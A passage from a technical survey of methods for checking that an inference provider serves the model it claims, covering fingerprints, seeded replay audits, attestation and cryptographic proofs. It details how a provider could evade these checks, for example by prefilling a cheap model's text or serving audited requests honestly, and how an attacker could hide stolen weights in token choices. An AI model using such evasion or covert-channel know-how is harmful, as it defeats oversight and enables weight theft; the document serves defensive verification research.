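Recording the logits reduced the server's throughput by 0.3% for the two models in the table and by up to 1.0% for two mixture-of-experts models. An audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary reply. The researchers call this overhead negligible because they expect fewer than one request in 100,000 to be audited. At the 3,000 audits a day they propose, the rate would be that low only for a provider with over 300 million daily requests. Keeping the rate that low for a smaller provider would mean fewer audits a day, so the provider would take longer to catch.

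### Processing a text without having written it

A provider can return log-probabilities or activations that match the claimed model's even when another model wrote the text. It generates the reply with a cheap model, runs the finished text through the claimed model in prefill, and sends the numbers from that run. The verifier's replay does the same calculation and gets the same numbers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say that fingerprints show only that a text and its activations are consistent, not that the model's sampler produced the text.

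They reply that this cheat gains the provider little. To compute the right fingerprints, the provider still has to run the claimed model over the whole text, which they say takes as much computation and memory as the provider hoped to save.

This is only partly true, because by their own estimate prefill has three to five times the throughput of generation. Suppose that the cost of generating a token is proportional to a model's size, and set the cost of honest generation at 100:

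| Swap | Generating with the small model | Prefill with the claimed model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B replaced by 8B | 11 | 20–33 | 31–45 |
| 32B replaced by 14B | 44 | 20–33 | 64–77 |

The first provider would still save 55% to 69% of the computing cost, compared with 89% if it did not have to return numbers. The second would save 23% to 36% instead of 56%. These rough figures leave out the memory needed to keep both models loaded. Honest providers can also get part of this saving through speculative decoding, which reduces the incentive to cheat. But having to return numbers does not by itself make a large swap unprofitable.

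Reducing the computation needed for verification makes the problem worse, since a cheating provider runs the same calculation as the verifier. Wang and colleagues claim that verification takes about 1% of the computation of inference. In one of their tests on a model with seven billion weights, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifier's replay took 33. If a provider could also process finished text that efficiently, it would need very little extra computation to return the right numbers.

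The provider should have to send the numbers, or a hash of them, with every reply, as in IMMACULATE. If it has to produce them only when someone asks for an audit, it can skip the second run for all other replies.

An operator could process the prompt with the claimed model and then switch to a cheaper one for the reply. Singh says that LOGIC solves this problem because it checks positions in the reply, and that TOPLOC misses the switch because it checks only the prompt. In fact, TOPLOC's fingerprints also cover the generated tokens. LOGIC catches the switch if the operator returns the cheaper model's log-probabilities, but an operator who runs the finished reply through the claimed model can return the right log-probabilities and pass both tests.

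### Checking the tokens against the states

To close this gap, the verifier has to check that the returned tokens follow from the supplied numbers. Wang and colleagues consider this attack in VeriLLM, a system for networks whose operators do not trust each other. The verifier recomputes the final activations, or hidden states, converts them to logits and checks whether the claimed model would have chosen each returned token. If a smaller model wrote the text, some of its tokens will differ from the claimed model's choices, even though the activations match.

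In the protocol's formula, the verifier compares only the last token with the token that has the highest logit. This check is weak because even a small model will often agree on one token, especially the marker that ends a reply. The security analysis assumes checks at several positions, which work much better. If the two models agreed on each token independently with 80% probability, checking one position would catch the swap 20% of the time, and checking 20 positions would catch it 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that VeriLLM detected more than 99.8% of forged outputs in their tests.

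Comparing with the highest logit also works only for greedy decoding. With random sampling, the cross-check instead compares seeded margins computed from the same forward pass. For critical applications, Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both fingerprints, to check the calculation, and tokens, to check the sampler.

VeriLLM's second defence depends on how its network is organized. Several computers each run some of the model's layers, and a scheduler passes signed states between them one token at a time, so a computer in the middle can't wait for a finished text and process it all at once. A company that runs the whole model on its own servers doesn't have this restriction.

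*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real use of TOPLOC. The project trained a reasoning model on text generated by volunteers' untrusted computers. Its validators used TOPLOC to check the computation, up to 100 times faster than the original generation, and ran separate checks on the sampling and the data. They could test a random selection of batches, rewarding valid ones and penalizing invalid ones, so contributors did not know which batches would be tested.

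In IMMACULATE, the provider's record also includes the random number used to sample the tokens, and the enclave checks that this number and the recorded logits produce the returned tokens. If a provider returned a smaller model's text but recorded the claimed model's logits, the check would fail wherever the two models would have drawn different tokens. The provider could alter the logits at those positions to produce the returned token, but this would increase the distance from the full-precision model.

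Guo and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that a rational provider gains nothing by inventing logits, because if it could afford to compute logits closer to the claimed model's, it could have used that better calculation to serve customers. They overlook that a provider may be able to afford to compute the claimed model's logits for a finished text but not to generate the text with that model. The check on the random draws is what protects against a provider that does this.

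## What a passed check does not show

A passed replay is evidence about the requests the verifier checked. How much it shows about the provider's other requests depends on how the verifier chose which ones to check. Even on the checked requests, the provider has a little freedom to choose tokens and still pass, and the result is only as reliable as the verifier's own weights, software and records.

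### Requests that the provider can recognize

Many audits use requests that stand out from normal traffic, such as the temperature-zero requests that the greedy test needs or published benchmark questions. A dishonest provider could run the claimed model for these requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Karvonen and colleagues expect temperature-zero checks to catch honest mistakes, such as a wrong tokenization format, because these affect all requests alike, but they warn that the checks would miss selective cheating. Cai and colleagues describe the same weakness in audits with well-known prompts, and add that the provider could also return the claimed model's log-probabilities for those prompts.

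A customer can keep the provider from giving checked replies special treatment by saving the prompts, replies, settings and seeds from its normal use and later replaying a random selection. The provider has to send each reply before the customer chooses which ones to replay, so it cannot know which will be checked. The shared seed makes this possible at whatever temperature the customer normally uses.

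Such a check requires more cooperation than a greedy one, because the API has to accept a seed with each request and sample in a way the verifier can reproduce. The published methods do not yet include a tested way to handle speculative decoding. The selection also has to be unpredictable. Rinberg and colleagues, who designed their system for a company that checks its own servers, suggest making the selection inside protected hardware, so that an attacker on those servers cannot predict or influence it.

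They also calculate how many messages to sample. If 1% of messages are altered, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of containing at least one altered message, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of containing at least 100. The larger sample is often needed because a single altered message may be too short for the test to flag.

A customer who checks its own traffic learns nothing about how the provider treats other customers. An auditor could check everyone's traffic, but would have to process private conversations to do so. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and examining a user's traffic more closely only if the count passes a limit.

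A pass can also go out of date. Some of the results that Wu and colleagues got for resellers changed within three weeks.

### A small share of wrong tokens

Random selection ensures that the sample contains some of the wrong replies, but they may be too few to move the average. The rounded figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how quickly the test weakens. A batch of 300 tokens from the 4-bit copy averages about 3.3 standard errors above the honest mean of zero. The copy's margins have a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.04 for honest margins.

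If only 10% of the tokens come from the copy, the mean margin falls from 0.04 to 0.004. The standard deviation falls as well, because most of the margins are now honest:

√( 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × (0.21² + 0.04²) − 0.004² ) ≈ 0.077

To be 3.3 standard errors above the honest mean again, the batch needs

n = (3.3 × 0.077 / 0.004)² ≈ 4,000

tokens instead of 300. The formula that also allows for variation among honest batches gave a similar figure, 4,700. The same calculation for other shares gives:

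| Share of tokens from the 4-bit copy | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 300 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 630 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.077 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.045 | 140,000 |

These numbers assume that the tokens are independent, that the copy's tokens are scattered at random through the batch, and that the honest mean is exactly zero. The last assumption matters most for small shares, because the honest mean could be almost 0.005 before rounding, which is more than the shift the verifier is looking for. A verifier would have to measure its own honest baseline much more precisely.

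If the provider sent whole requests to the copy, the copy's tokens would be grouped in whole replies instead of scattered through the batch. A batch of 4,000 tokens contains only 16 replies of 250 tokens each, so if the copy handled 10% of requests, there would be a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) that it wrote none of them. Scoring ten tokens from each of 400 replies would be safer. The verifier can also judge each reply separately and count the unusual ones, as *API-TAIL* does without a seed.

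Scoring more tokens also does not remove steady differences between honest setups, such as the mean margin of 0.02 that Qwen3-30B-A3B had on an A100. A provider with H200s that produced 10% of this model's tokens with the 4-bit copy, whose mean margin is 0.05, would have a mean margin of about 0.005. A verifier that accepts A100s has to set its threshold above 0.02, so this provider would pass however many tokens the verifier scored. Its mean margin would reach 0.02 only if the 4-bit copy produced about 40% of the tokens.

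Counting the tokens that the top-k and top-p filters exclude would not help much in this case, because they would make up about 0.12% of the mixture and they make up 0.11% to 0.12% of the output of three honest vLLM setups. For Llama, they would make up about 0.13% of the mixture and at most 0.05% of the honest setups' output, so a larger sample would still separate the two. If the provider discloses its hardware, a verifier can lower the floor for a noisy model by using the same hardware.

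### The freedom that tolerance leaves

A provider can pass the check on every reply and still have some choice over the text. To avoid accusing honest providers, the verifier has to accept any token that could plausibly have ranked first because of rounding, so when two tokens nearly tie, the provider can return either one.

Rinberg and colleagues measure this freedom because a thief could use it. An attacker who controls a company's server could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary replies by choosing between acceptable tokens, and an accomplice outside could decode the choices. The researchers estimate, for each token at position t, the chance that an honest run with the same seed would have produced it. The acceptable set A_t contains every token for which this chance is at least a threshold τ. A choice from the set can carry at most log₂ |A_t| bits, so a whole reply can carry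 at most

Σ_t log₂ |A_t|

bits. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, a position with two carries one bit, and a position with four carries two. If 98 of 100 positions allow one token and the other two positions allow two, the text can carry 2 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. A free choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would carry about 17 bits per token.

A stricter threshold makes the sets smaller but rejects more honestly generated tokens. To improve this tradeoff, Rinberg and colleagues use their rank check to divide the tokens that fail the threshold into "suspicious" ones, which are among the reference model's top candidates, and "dangerous" ones, which are not. With a cutoff of eight candidates, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits. The verifier can then tolerate a few suspicious tokens and raise an alarm only for dangerous ones.

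The test used 500 chat prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the acceptable choices could carry less than 0.5% of the information that a free choice of tokens could, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. If a server sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The protection was slightly weaker with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found the bound weaker on high-entropy text, where the slowdown was only by a factor of 60 to 118.

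Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in their abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their list of contributions. They probably intended the smaller figure, because their plots show the rate in percent and the abstract may have lost the percent sign. The rate applies to single tokens, and at either figure one flagged token is not enough for an accusation. At 0.01%, about one honest 500-token reply in 20 would contain a token wrongly classed as dangerous, and at 1% such replies would contain an average of five.

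The bound leaves a provider very little room to return different text under a fixed seed. But if "yes" and "no" nearly tie at the start of an answer, the provider could always return the one it prefers, and every answer would pass. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server settle near ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would remove most of this choice. Tests that use only sampled text leave the provider far more freedom, because they accept any replies typical of the model.

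### What the verifier has to trust

Replay compares a provider with a reference, so an error in the reference can cause a false pass or a false failure. The verifier needs the right weights, which it can check by comparing the hash of its files with one from the developer. It also has to trust its software. If the provider and the verifier use the same faulty version of an inference engine, their tokens may agree and the fault may go unnoticed.

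Rinberg and colleagues discuss how a company could protect a verifier from an attacker who already controls its inference servers. The verifier can be slow, so its code can be simple and easy to review. Separate teams could run several verifiers on isolated machines. The company could also use a copy of its code from before the attacker got in.

A replay will also pass if the log contains the reply the model should have given but the customer received a different one. To protect the log, Rinberg and colleagues propose storing a hash of every request and reply in a structure that exposes later changes. This does not detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded, so something outside the inference server has to do the logging. Customers who save their own requests and replies do not depend on the provider's log.

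The seed must also be outside the provider's control. Otherwise the provider could generate several replies with different seeds and return the one it prefers. Each reply would be a correct output for its seed, with margins near zero. The customer can choose the seed, or the API can calculate it from a random number the customer supplies. Activation fingerprints do not solve this problem, because a provider can compute genuine activations for text that came from elsewhere.

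### Hardware attestation

A provider can instead run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. When the server starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer can compare this signed statement, called an attestation, with the expected measurements of the serving software and the weights.

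Attestation covers every request that the protected server handles, so it does not depend on sampling or a statistical threshold. Cai and colleagues consider it the most robust protection against swaps made in software. Customers have to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. They also need to know what the measurements should be, which Cai and colleagues say requires open-source serving software and a way to verify the model's hash. Attestation confirms which program ran but does not detect bugs in it, so a fault like the one in Anthropic's token selection could pass attestation, although a replay could reveal it.

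Protection now slows well-configured servers only slightly. In 2025, Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 and found that protection reduced throughput by 15% with a single request and by 3% with 64 requests at once. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1% to 3% on newer B200 GPUs with suitable settings, but 30% to 40% in some configurations with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection withstands an attack.

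Most of the avoidable loss comes from encrypting the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a synthetic test, a server that sent about 181 separate commands for every decoding step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When the server sent the whole step as one command, the ratio fell to 1.04.

Attestation suits closed models because the weights stay encrypted and the customer sees only a hash. If the developer is also the provider, the hash proves that the model is the same one that ran yesterday or that an auditor examined, but the customer must still trust the developer about what that model is. *FlashProve-Next* notes that the scheme works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

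### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, a customer doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights, and later attaches a proof that these weights produced a particular reply. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025) called such proofs impractical, citing a system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence through a 32-billion-weight Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg also describes FlashProve, published by Anthropic in 2026, which hides the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking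 only a small random part of the computation.

| System | What a valid proof establishes | Reported cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | An integer version of the model produced every token, including the random draws | 41–50 times the computing time of the reply | No |
| FlashProve | By default, that one token is the greedy continuation of a 1,024-token text | 71–93 times the prefill time of an ordinary server | Yes |
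| *FlashProve-Next* | The share of wrong computation and the share of wrong tokens are each below a limit | 450 seconds of GPU time in a test with a 0.6-billion-weight model | Designed to, but the security proof for the tested version is incomplete |
| Protocol by Anchuri and colleagues | A random path through the network's activations is consistent with the weights | Milliseconds | No |

Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The provider cannot freely choose the random draws, because the customer supplies part of the seed's input. The check allows no tolerance for rounding, because the model uses only integers and every step has one correct result.

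The provider has to serve this integer version, which differs somewhat from the original model. The integer version of the Qwen2.5 model had the same most probable token as the 16-bit version at only 86.3% of positions. The difference in ability may be smaller than this suggests. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit versions on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test.

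Sable does not suit closed models, because each proof reveals a little about the weights and roughly 20,000 proofs would leak them. For open models, a replay is much cheaper, since a whole greedy audit can cost less than proving one long request. A proof is useful when the customer cannot run the model or needs certainty about one specific reply.

FlashProve is designed for closed models, and Anthropic has applied it to a Llama 4 model with 400 billion weights. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, it does not check random sampling, and a provider can cut a reply short and still produce a valid proof for the shorter reply. FlashProve also proves an integer version of the model. That version's greedy token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

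In the protocol by Anchuri and colleagues, the server commits to all the activations it computed. The verifier picks one output at random and traces a path back to the input, checking one neuron per layer. In tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the protocol exposed models that behaved very differently from the claimed one. Its guarantee does not cover small changes, so it cannot replace a test that detects quantization.

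*FlashProve-Next* checks only random samples of the computation, and it has to allow for rounding because providers keep their ordinary floating-point software. By default, a provider could skip almost 50% of the computation, or substitute almost 50% of the tokens, and still produce a valid proof. The paper argues that realistic cheating exceeds this limit, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes the whole computation wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.
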